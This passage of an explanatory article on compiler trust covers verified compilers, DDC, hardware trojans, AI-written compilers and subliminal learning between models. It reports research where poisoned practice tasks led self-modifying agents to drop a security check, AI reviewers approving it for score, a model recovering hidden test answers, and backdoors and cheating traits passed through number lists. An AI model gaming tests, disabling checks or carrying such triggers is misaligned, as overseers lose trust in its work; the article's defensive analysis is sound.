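The C code from these diagrams copies many small blocks of memory. CompCert handled the copies slowly, using the same kind of unproved OCaml code that had contained the error on four processors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a replacement in a variant named Chamois-CompCert. An unproved program looks for neighbouring copies to merge, a proved checker accepts or rejects each proposal, and a fully proved step then expands the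 copies into simpler instructions. The aim was faster code, but the change also means that users no longer have to trust the OCaml code it replaced.

### Compiling the compiler inside the proof assistant

CakeML, a language based on Standard ML, avoids the OCaml step. Its developers used the logic of HOL4, another proof assistant, to write the compiler as a function that turns source programs into machine code. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) explains how the compiler compiled itself inside that logic.

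1. The developers prove that, for every valid program x, the machine code F(x) behaves as x does.
2. A tool in HOL4 writes a CakeML program p that does the same job as F, and proves that it does.
3. HOL4 works out F(p) step by step, as a logical calculation. The result is a theorem of the form F(p) = m, where m is a particular list of bytes.

By step 1, m behaves as p does, and by step 2, p does the same job as F. So m is a binary of the compiler and has been proved correct.

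A GCC build starts from an existing binary, b₀, which may carry a backdoor. The bootstrap F(p) = m replaces b₀ with a mathematical function, F, which has no bytes for an attacker to alter. According to Myreen, CakeML was the first project to bootstrap a verified compiler entirely in this way.

The theorem still allows the machine code to stop early if it runs out of memory. The project has since developed a way to prove memory limits for particular programs. Other languages can also share the proof. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a language for device drivers, the programs that operate hardware, whose compiler reuses the lower half of CakeML's. The theorem for this compiler states that the compiled program has the same input and output as the source, given enough stack space, a region of working memory.

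### Checking one binary at a time

seL4 is an operating system kernel with a formal proof about its C source. One might expect its developers to compile it with CompCert, but they use GCC and check the resulting binary against the source. This is translation validation, which treats the compiler as a black box and asks only whether this one translation is right.

Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, as saying that nobody could be certain the proofs of seL4 and CompCert make the same assumptions about what a C program means. seL4's proof is in the proof assistant Isabelle and CompCert's is in Coq, which uses a different logic, so there could be a gap between the proofs even if both are correct.

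The check should also detect a trusting-trust attack. If a tampered GCC added a backdoor to the kernel, the binary would do something that its source does not, and the validation should fail. This does not require a second compiler, GCC's source or identical bytes. Whether two programs behave the same is undecidable in general, but a proof may well be possible for one particular translation. The result applies only to this binary. It does not show that GCC is sound, and people have to repeat the work for the next program.

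### Does a proof only move the problem?

A proof moves the problem to the proof assistant, which is itself a compiled program. HOL4 is written in ML, so a tampered ML compiler could produce a HOL4 that accepts a false theorem about CakeML or displays the wrong bytes for m. *Metamath Zero* (2019) explains that the obvious remedy, compiling HOL4 with CakeML, did not work at the time because CakeML lacked parts of ML that HOL4 needs. The CakeML team had written a smaller proof checker, Candle, that CakeML could compile, but Candle could not handle much of the reasoning in the compiler's own proof.

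Even a closed circle would not settle the matter, because a tampered HOL4 could approve its own replacement, much as Thompson's compiler reproduced itself.

Proof assistants also have ordinary bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. One of them let a user prove "false", and therefore anything, by defining a type with more than 255 cases. They consider it very unlikely that anyone would rely on such a bug by mistake, and they assume that CompCert's designers would not do so on purpose. But an outside contributor might, repeating the `sudo` trick with a faulty proof checker in place of the faulty compiler.

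Shifting trust to a proof checker is still worthwhile. In Coq, the tools that help people find proofs do not need to be sound, because a smaller core program checks the finished proof. Coq also comes with a second, partly independent checker that can recheck it. Checkers only accept or reject a proof, so two unrelated ones can confirm each other without producing identical files, the requirement that made DDC so laborious. An attacker would have to corrupt both checkers to get a false proof accepted.

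Proofs and DDC support each other. DDC can show that a proof assistant's binary matches its source. Wheeler's theorem assumes that the trusted compiler translates the parent compiler's source correctly, and a verified compiler would replace that assumption with a proof, if it can compile that source.

A user must also check that the file on disk is the binary the theorem describes. CakeML offers its bootstrapped binaries for download, and a proof about the original binary does not apply to a file that somebody substituted in transit.

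A proof about machine code also relies on an accurate description of the processor. In a variant of CompCert for a processor made by Kalray, the description specified that a certain kind of load from an invalid address returns 0. The chip does that for only some of the addresses that CompCert treats as invalid. The proofs passed despite this error, which the developers later corrected.

### The kernel and the firmware

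The kernel controls the data that every other program reads, including the program that compares two files. Wheeler describes how a tampered system could store two copies of a compiler, run the bad one, and return the clean one whenever a program reads the file. The remedy is to shut the machine down and read its disk from another computer. The system could instead store the clean copy and replace it with the bad one when it runs, so the tester also has to include the kernel among the programs that DDC checks. Reviewing source on the suspect machine has the same problem, because the machine may display a different file from the one it compiles.

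Another approach is to keep fewer binaries. The Tiny C Compiler can compile the Linux kernel from source while the computer starts, and the computer then runs the result. live-bootstrap keeps even fewer binaries and builds its own kernels.

Firmware, such as the BIOS that starts a PC, is software, and so is microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out its more complicated operations. Wheeler argues that DDC works on both as it does on a compiler, as long as the tester has the source, which manufacturers usually keep to themselves.

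### The processor

Checking for most hardware attacks does not require DDC. Reviewers can inspect a chip's design for harmful circuits, and designers can rerun a design tool and compare the results to check whether someone altered its output. Wheeler's DDC method is for the rarer case in which hardware corrupts the making of later hardware, which then does the same.

He thinks that attack is far less likely than its software version. A compiler and its next version are similar programs, whereas a chip-making machine works with light and chemicals, and it is hard to build a trigger at that level that recognises one particular design. Hardware can also be attacked in easier ways. He mentions 3-D printers that print many of their own parts as a case to watch, especially if they contain chips.

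To apply DDC to a chip, the tester needs an independent way to produce it, perhaps in simulation, and a way to tell whether two chips are equal. Software files can easily be compared bit by bit, but every real chip has small defects, so a very sensitive instrument would detect differences everywhere. Wheeler suggests combining electron microscopes with electrical tests until the tester can claim equality with an acceptable probability.

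Finding out what the chip should look like is also hard. Chips include ready-made components from other companies, and contracts may forbid the designers to see inside them. Factories adjust the layout for physical effects at small scales and may not disclose the changes. The complete "correct" design needed for the comparison may therefore not exist in any one place. Even if one chip passes, every other chip from the same factory needs its own examination, because chips cannot be compared by hash.

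Later research has mostly made chips look harder to check. On his web page, Wheeler points to a study of Trojans made by altering dopants, the impurities that make a transistor work, without changing the wiring. He also describes A2, a sabotaged processor that researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated in 2016. Its malicious circuit can be as small as one gate, the basic unit of a chip's logic, and acts only after an unlikely sequence of events. A single employee at the factory could add it. In 2019, however, researchers in Switzerland and the United States reported an X-ray method that might map a whole chip without damaging it. Designers could use it to compare a chip with its plans, though a map of the wiring would not necessarily reveal altered dopants.

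Proofs can remove some of the need for trust. Andreas Lööw designed a small processor, Silver, and proved that it carries out its instructions correctly. Together with CakeML's compiler, this gives theorems that connect a program's specification to the processor's design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The proofs do not cover the manufactured chip.

Repeating a build on an unrelated processor can expose a processor that alters the output, but one with a backdoor like A2 could leave every build unchanged and act only when the finished program runs.

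| Layer | Check available | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | reading it, with tools that flag misleading constructs | whatever reviewers miss, and correct code that a compiler bug turns into a backdoor |
| Compiler binary | DDC or a full-source bootstrap | bugs and backdoors in the compiler's source |
| Compiler's translation | a proof, as for CompCert and CakeML | unproved tools around the proved part, and the descriptions of the language and processor |
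| One finished program | translation validation, as for seL4, or running builds from several compilers | the validation tools, bugs that the compilers share, and every other program |
| Proof checker | a second checker, and DDC on the checker's binary | bugs or tampering that affect both checkers, and theorems that promise too little |
| Kernel | including it in DDC, or building it during the bootstrap | mistakes and malice in its source |
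| Firmware and microcode | DDC, if the source is available | almost everything, where the manufacturer keeps the source secret |
| Processor | builds on unrelated processors, microscopes and X-rays | circuits that act only when the program runs, and every chip that nobody examined |

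## What changes when AI systems write or modify the compiler?

DDC, bootstraps and proofs all start from the source code, which people still have to read. AI coding agents now write some of that source. An agent here is a language model that a control program runs in a loop with access to files and commands, so it can write code, run tests and act on the results.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

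In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* by Nicholas Carlini, one of its researchers. Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler, known as CCC, built a working Linux 6.9 kernel for PC, ARM and RISC-V processors and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

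Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, then merged its changes with the other agents' work. No agent directed the others. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever passed them.

This broke down at the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC:

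1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC.
2. If the kernel worked, CCC had handled its share correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the script moved some of CCC's files over to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the faulty ones.

Each agent could then chase a different bug in different files.

GCC also supplied parts that the agents could not. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the kernel allows 32 KB for that code. CCC's version was more than 60 KB, so CCC called GCC to compile it instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

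CCC soon needed less help from GCC. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu, 2026), a blogger's test from 8 February, already lists an assembler and a linker among the parts that Claude wrote. By 28 March, according to *claudes-c-compiler* (AUR, 2026), the page for a user-made Arch Linux package, GCC's assembler, linker and 16-bit code were optional, but building CCC still required Rust's tools.

### What outside testers found

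Regehr (2026), who helped build the `sudo` backdoor from a compiler bug, tested CCC with Csmith and YARPGen, two random C program generators from his research group. YARPGen can compute what its programs should print, while a tester has to compile Csmith's programs with two compilers and compare the results. Somebody had already posted poor results for CCC from both generators.

Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references for correct behaviour. Codex made 11 repairs.

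| Random programs from | CCC as published | After 11 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 14 of 101 miscompiled | none in about 200,000 |
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 miscompiled | none in about 200,000 |

Most of the bugs involved the size and sign of numbers. In C, `-8u` is an unsigned number, so on a PC it wraps around to 4,294,967,288, but CCC could treat it as −8. Regehr called these surface-level mistakes and did not think his group had ever found a similar one in GCC.

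Two weeks earlier, Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, had been more pessimistic, arguing in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the agents had tuned CCC to its tests and that it would not handle other programs well. Regehr had also thought this possible, but a compiler built only to pass its tests would have needed far more than 11 repairs. But his result covers only the part of C that his generators produce. Outside that part, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a review by an experienced compiler writer on The Shape of Code, found that CCC accepts many programs that a C compiler has to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records.

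CCC's output is also slow. Even with every optimisation on, it is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. shbhmrzd's *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* reports that programs built with the two compilers printed the same results on tests of floating-point arithmetic, macros and function pointers. But CCC's code repeatedly stored values in memory and loaded them straight back, and its binary still contained a message from a block of code that could never run.

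### Is this Thompson's circle?

CCC compiles C, but the agents wrote it in Rust, so it never compiles its own source. A self-copying trigger in its binary would therefore have nothing to act on. Recompiling CCC with a sound Rust compiler would remove any changes made by tampering with that binary.

CCC is built with the Rust compiler, which compiles itself. Running DDC on a CCC binary would therefore require a second way to build the Rust compiler, such as the mrustc chain.

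A longer circle, like the one between Wheeler's Java and C compilers, could form if CCC helped build the Rust compiler that builds CCC. CCC can do little of that now, because the official Rust compiler contains LLVM, which is written in C++. Nobody has reported a backdoor in CCC.

### Source that nobody reads

The more immediate risk is in CCC's source. If a CCC binary passed DDC, it would do what the 100,000 lines specify, but hardly anybody knows in detail what that is. Carlini used tests to steer the agents. Regehr asked in his post whether Codex's repairs were good and answered, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." ("Vibe coded" means that an AI wrote the program and nobody studied the code.) Lattner looked through the project's history, and the Shape of Code review is based on a few hours of reading.

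The Shape of Code counted 106,000 lines in 351 files. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, which is quick for compiler code, a reviewer would need 530 hours, or about 13 working weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review would cost $53,000, well over twice what the agents cost. Writing code by hand was expensive, but it meant that somebody had thought about each line at least once.

Reading the source code quickly does not help much. The agents left a guide in each of the 32 source directories, 560 lines long on average, and The Shape of Code found the code surprisingly well organised. Yet one part of the compiler, which should make programs compute a repeated expression only once, had no effect on the machine code in the reviewer's tests. The defect is harmless, but anyone relying on the names and guides would have believed that the optimisation worked. DDC cannot find such a defect, because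 a binary that faithfully matches the source has it too.

Testing also leaves a gap, because the agents' tests checked whether CCC translated known programs correctly, and Thompson's compiler would have passed such tests. Carlini, a former penetration tester, wrote that the project left him uneasy because programmers may deploy software they have never verified themselves.

Agents also modify compilers already in use. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes *PeepholeBench*, a test in which agents add small optimisations to LLVM, each replacing a few instructions with better ones. No agent matched human experts at producing changes that were both correct and worthwhile. The tested models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer ones may do better. A wrong optimisation in LLVM matters more than a bug in CCC, because LLVM compiles far more programs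 and the `sudo` experiment needed only one miscompiled formula.

### Giving the agent a proof to write

One way to reduce how much code people must read is to require the agent to prove its code correct. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote in the proof assistant Lean under human supervision.

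Axon's basic translation steps have proofs that cover every program. Its optimisations lack such proofs, so each one must output a certificate with the changed program, explaining step by step how the new program follows the old one. A checker tests 31 conditions, for instance that the new program cannot divide by zero where the old one would not have. If a condition fails, Axon discards the optimisation and keeps the old program. A separate proof shows that if the checker accepts a change, every result of the new program is one that the old program could have produced.

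An agent could thus write a careless or even malicious optimisation without causing Axon to mistranslate a program, as long as Lean is sound. A person still has to read the definition of what a source program means, the model of the processor, and the unproved code that reads programs and prints assembly.

Rinard then had another agent test Axon. The agent generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, ran each one on a real processor and in Axon's model of one, and compared the results. Other tests looked for rejected certificates. Most of the random inputs exposed a defect or rejection, but after a small number of automatic repairs, fresh inputs exposed none. Rinard read the repairs and found no sign that the agent had merely made the tests pass.

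The repair agent may change the processor model and then update the proofs to fit. This is sometimes the right fix, because the model can be wrong. But an agent could also get a false result accepted by altering the definitions that the proof refers to, so human review is most useful there. This is an inference from Axon's design, and Rinard reports no such case.

### An agent that runs on its own work

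Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. Bun also translates TypeScript into JavaScript and combines many source files into one, so it handles other programs much as a compiler does. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, then moved it from the language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published on 8 July, Sumner (2026) discloses that an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work.

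The old code ran to 535,496 lines without comments, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and Sumner had expected a rewrite to occupy a small team for a year. He prepared for about three hours with Claude before any code was written. The announcement came late in the story. wesl (2026), in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a critical post from 18 May, dates the start to 4 May and the merging of about a million lines to roughly a week later. ("RIIR" stands for "rewrite it in Rust".)

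Sumner said that every Claude Code release since 17 June uses the Rust version. Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy when the newest public release was 1.3.14.

Claude Code now runs on Bun, a program that Claude largely wrote, and Claude Code may also write Bun's next version. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Bun or in Claude Code, but a tampered copy could act through two routes.

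Bun does not compile Rust, so a tampered Bun could add a payload while its successor is being compiled only if Bun also ran scripts during that build. A script could then swap a source file, as SUNSPOT did with Orion. Rebuilding on a clean machine would expose the swap.

A tampered Bun could also alter what the agent reads or writes, so that the agent puts the payload into Bun's source. The malicious code would then stay in the project's history, where anyone could find it, unlike Thompson's, which no longer appeared in the source. This protects users only as far as people review the code carefully, and at 200 lines an hour, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read a million lines. wesl describes the port as meant to be a one-to-one translation, which makes review easier because a reviewer can compare the old and new code side by side.

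The move from Zig to Rust improved Bun's compiler ancestry in one respect. Zig's developers build their compiler starting from a large binary that nobody can check by reading, whereas a tester with enough time can rebuild the Rust compiler from source through mrustc.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some coding agents in research systems modify themselves. An agent solves a set of practice tasks, studies its results, and edits its own tools or instructions before the next round, while its language model stays the same. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, put three such systems in the position of Thompson's compiler. Their attacker controlled only the practice tasks and had no direct access to the agent or the model.

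The researchers wrote practice tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check, which was acceptable for those tasks but dangerous in general. Two of the three systems, unmodified in the relevant parts, then wrote themselves instructions to switch it off. Afterwards, they solved ten ordinary tasks three times each, and all 30 programs lacked the check. When the researchers used harmless practice tasks instead, all 30 programs included it.

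The attack's success depended on the system and the model. The third system's built-in instructions discourage changes that suit only particular tasks, and the attack worked there only after the researchers altered them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not make the flaw a default in the altered third system but adopted it in the other two. The attack mostly failed with other planted flaws.

Thompson's compiler always satisfied c(s, b\*) = b\* exactly. No such equation holds for an agent, but Roesner and Kohno found that the contamination often persisted. They let a contaminated version of the third system continue on clean tasks, and it still left out the check in 28 of 30 programs, because nothing in the new tasks gave it a reason to remove the old tool. With general security tasks, the figure was 27 of 30. Tasks designed to penalise this flaw lowered it to 8, but writing them requires knowing what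 to look for.

Here, too, the flaw was written in plain language or ordinary code, in the agents' own instructions and tools, where a person could have read and deleted it. One system had a committee of three AI reviewers to catch such flaws, but they approved the change. In one run, all three recommended making it unconditional because it raised the score.

This suggests that the practice tasks, prompts and documents an agent reads belong among the inputs to a build, like the compiler and its libraries. In *Trusting Trust in 2026*, gvrooyen makes a similar point about the model, the software around it and everything it takes in. Malka and colleagues, whose tampered `strip` carried a backdoor through a whole distribution, cite an older argument that any program reading untrusted input can take the compiler's role in the attack. That argument would apply to coding agents, which read a great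 deal of untrusted input.

### A cheap second compiler

The same agents could also help defend against the attack by writing the second compiler that some languages lack. If agents can produce a C compiler in two weeks for $20,000, writing one for Haskell or recent versions of OCaml becomes much more practical.

The defects that make CCC a poor everyday compiler, such as slow generated code and missing error checks, matter little in this role. CCC compiles C, so it could be tried on the Tiny C Compiler, Go 1.4, or versions of GCC before 4.8, which did not need a C++ compiler. Several bugs Regehr found in CCC resemble the tcc defect that spoiled Wheeler's first run, so a tester should start from the repaired version.

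No published DDC run appears to have used an AI-written compiler as the trusted one. In such a run, the tester would have to avoid responding to a mismatch by telling an agent to fix the trusted compiler until stage2 equals the compiler under test. If the compiler under test has a backdoor, the agent could succeed only by reproducing that backdoor, perhaps by copying the suspect file into place.

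That is plausible, since Roesner and Kohno noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovering the hidden tests and model answers for its tasks from the project's stored history. So the agent must never see the binary being checked. Its repairs should be based on other evidence, such as random programs or the text of the language standard, as Regehr's were.

### Would two AI-written compilers be independent?

Lattner saw nothing novel in CCC. Its internal design uses the same concepts as LLVM's, and he thought Claude had essentially translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Carlini calls CCC a clean-room implementation, one written without looking at existing compilers, because the agents had no internet access. The Shape of Code searched for a selection of CCC's comments elsewhere and found no matches. These statements are compatible, since a model can reproduce a design from its training data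 without copying the text.

A trusting-trust backdoor exists only in binaries, so a model that learned from GCC's clean source cannot have picked one up from it. For DDC, CCC's reliance on GCC is therefore much less worrying than a shared parent compiler would be. CCC may still have inherited GCC's ordinary bugs, because those do appear in source and the agents also used GCC to decide what was correct.

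N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, relies on their versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson's experiment provided evidence against that assumption, but as Wheeler replied, DDC needs only one correct translation of one program.

The reply still works for accidents when AI models write the compilers, but it is weaker against an attacker. If one company's model maintains the compiler under test and also writes the trusted one, a person who can influence that model can tamper with both compilers, and a hidden trait in the model can also affect both. The two backdoors would still have to lead to the same bytes, which is hard, but the attacker no longer has to tamper with separate products from separate sources.

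To measure how often AI-written compilers fail on the same programs, researchers could have two models each write a C compiler and use existing tools to run both on the same random programs. If each failed on 14% of the programs, as CCC did with Csmith, and the failures were independent, both would fail on about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). A much higher share would suggest that the second compiler adds less as an independent check than it seems to. The share would also rise if some programs were harder to compile than others, so the test should include a pair of human-written compilers for comparison.

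McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes using several models against a tampered one in a different way. Each model writes its own solution to the same task, and the other models rate how natural it looks to them. For a solution c made of the tokens (words or parts of words) w₁ to wₙ, model M's rating is the average

L(c, M) = (1/n) · Σ log P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁, M),

where P is the probability that M gives to each token after the ones before it. The solution with the highest average rating from the other models wins.

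McDanel assumes that the models have different origins and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole. The second assumption fails for most backdoors. If a 1,000-token solution contains ten malicious tokens that score −8 each and the rest average −0.5, the overall score drops only from −0.5 to −0.575. A clean but unusual style could easily lower it more. McDanel did not test the proposal. For a compiler, DDC has the advantage that a single differing byte is enough to fail the check.

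### Can AI find the backdoor in the binary?

An agent might also inspect the suspect binary directly, which Wheeler thought impractical to do by hand. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, tested this with the BinaryAudit benchmark. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave agents the binaries without source, along with standard tools for translating machine code into a readable form. To pass, an agent usually had to name the address of the backdoored function.

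The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. In one case, its predecessor, Opus 4.5, found a backdoor in a web server in five minutes. It listed which parts of the server could run system commands, saw one that had no obvious reason to, and traced it to a function whose name, `li_check_debug_header`, was still in the file.

In another case, Opus 4.6 found the right function and the exact instruction that passed text from the network to a command shell. It then concluded that the program probably had a legitimate reason to run commands, and moved on without checking where the text came from.

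False alarms were as serious a problem. Across all models, 28% of the answers on clean binaries reported something that was not there. If one binary in 10,000 had a backdoor, scanning all 10,000 at those rates would give about 2,800 false alarms and an even chance of catching the real backdoor. The team wants a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists better combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of backdoors with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% at its ordinary setting. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all of them had been clean binaries, one pass with no false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The newest models ranked include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger ones have come out since,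 so current systems may well score higher.

By the team's own account, the backdoors were also easy enough for a skilled person to spot without much trouble. The benchmark leaves out Go programs because the free tools could not handle them, so it does not show whether an agent would have found Cox's backdoor, which was in a Go compiler written in Go. Backdoors may also be harder to find in a compiler than in a web server, because a compiler normally recognises text and produces code in response.

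Agents look more useful after a failed DDC run. An agent could do much of the search for the cause of a mismatch, and a person could confirm each explanation by repeating the build with the supposed cause removed. A wrong explanation would then waste time but would not lead anyone to accept a bad binary.

### What would a sound process need?

No source sets out a complete procedure for toolchains that agents write or maintain, so the one below is inferred from the attacks and checks described so far.

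1. **People fix the seed before the agent starts, and the agent cannot write to it.** Otherwise it could alter the one file that every later rebuild trusts. A tiny seed like hex0 is best. An old release with a widely published hash is a workable second choice.
2. **The agent delivers source and never binaries.** This includes build scripts and test data, where the `xz` attacker hid the payload.
3. **A separate machine rebuilds the toolchain.** The agent has no access to it, and its kernel and build tools come from elsewhere, because a tampered `strip` or a program like SUNSPOT acts on whatever is built beside it.
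4. **The rebuild follows two routes that share as little as possible, and a small, well-understood program compares the results.** If an agent wrote one of the compilers, a model from another company should have written or maintained the other, and neither agent should see the expected result.
5. **People review every change to the source, not only the newest version.** Wheeler's pop-up attack puts a backdoor into one release and removes it from the next.

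The first four steps can run automatically, and Go's published rebuilding programs already do something similar for its releases. These steps ensure that a backdoor can only be in the source. The last step takes the most work, and agents make it harder by producing code faster than people can read it. AI reviewers can point people to suspicious passages, but Roesner and Kohno's committee shows why their approval should not count as a person's.

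A project can save reviewers' time by deciding what people must read first. Known backdoors have been in build scripts, code that looks for particular file or function names, and anything that reaches the network. Proofs like Axon's reduce the list further, to the definitions and the unproved code at the edges. The project would have to hold back all other changes until somebody had read them. At a million lines a week, that means accepting far less than the agents can write.

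## Do the same problems arise for AI models themselves?

An AI model, like a compiler binary, is a file that nobody can check by reading. It consists of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large language model. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the model fits a body of data. People can read the data and the training program, so these are loosely comparable to source code, and the weights to a binary.

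Several writers extend Thompson's warning to AI. Roesner and Kohno, and McDanel, borrowed his title for their papers on coding agents and code-writing models. gvrooyen begins with the newline byte that each Rust compiler passes to the next, then turns to language models. dybilar's *On Trusting Semantic-Level Trust*, an undated blog post labelled as AI-created from a human idea, compares Thompson's attack with a 2025 attack on compiled models. It calls the newer attack a "direct philosophical and technical descendant" of Thompson's lecture.

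Some similar problems arise for AI models. Models can pass hidden traits to other models, and compiling a model can change its behaviour. But neither effect works the way Thompson's compiler did, and DDC has no direct equivalent for models.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

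1. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. A typical answer begins "654, 823, 571".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls.

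When the researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's. In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, a student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats answered "cat" 87% of the time, while another student trained on the same lists by a different method did so 3% of the time.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a backdoor in the same way as the harmless liking for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write lists of numbers to train a student. The student saw no names or French during this training, but afterwards it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had not been trained on.

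This student learned from the finished lists and from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. Dubiński and colleagues also report a transfer from lists alone, but that required 4.5 million lists and a different kind of teacher.

In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat in a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

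Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to low-rank adapters, the training method behind the 87% figure. An adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns a correction to them, and its rank limits how complicated the correction can be. In their runs, the effect peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when training could change every weight. When Feng and colleagues tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the effect instead fell steadily as the rank rose. Training every weight also passed on the preference but needed far more data.

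Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the wording around a question, and the disagreement about rank does not affect this finding. One student, trained with the standard opening instruction of the Qwen models, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a paper on strengthening the effect, reports that the usual method worked well in only one of four models tested and failed to pass on a whole statement, "AI is superior to humans". The channel is too unreliable for an attacker to depend on, though developers still cannot rule it out.

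### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, which in its simplest form considers a single training step. Let w₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let L be the teacher's loss, a number that measures how badly it does its task. Training moves the teacher a small distance in the direction that lowers L:

Δ_T = −a∇L(w₀), with a > 0.

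The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that describes how this output changes when the weights change. The outputs of the two models differ by about JΔ_T, so the student's step is about

Δ_S = bJᵀJΔ_T, with b > 0.

Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = b‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction. Its loss on the teacher's task changes by about −(b/a)‖JΔ_T‖², which is zero or negative, so it usually gets better at a task it has never seen. The inequality holds for every input, which explains why filtering out suspicious data does not help. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, the guarantee fails, because the two models' outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the teacher's training.

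In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to real training, which takes many steps. The exact guarantee is lost, but part of the pull towards the teacher remains. They tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had spare outputs that played no part in its task, and the student learned only to copy those outputs on random noise. The student still became much better than chance at recognising digits, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

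The teacher and student need less in common when they are language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two shared, using the small open model families Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

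| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

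The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the model names the animal. All these rates are well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, though one makes it much stronger in Pythia. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

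### Does a different base model work like a trusted compiler?

A developer who needs training data from another model can choose a teacher with a different base model, much as DDC uses an unrelated second compiler. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with number lists, this removed most of the effect.

In DDC, a common ancestor is a problem only if somebody tampered with it. A teacher model can pass a trait to a student with the same base even if that base is clean, because identical weights contain the same accidental links between, say, certain numbers and cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting that adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student made the preference pass on more strongly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the student mostly learns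 one direction in its internal activity, the direction in which the instruction to love an animal had pushed the teacher. Different models represent ideas in different directions, which would explain why the trait passes poorly between them.

Diversity also protects less reliably here than in DDC. Tang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Among the small Pythia models, students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. Much of the effect came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, though none of those names appeared in the text.

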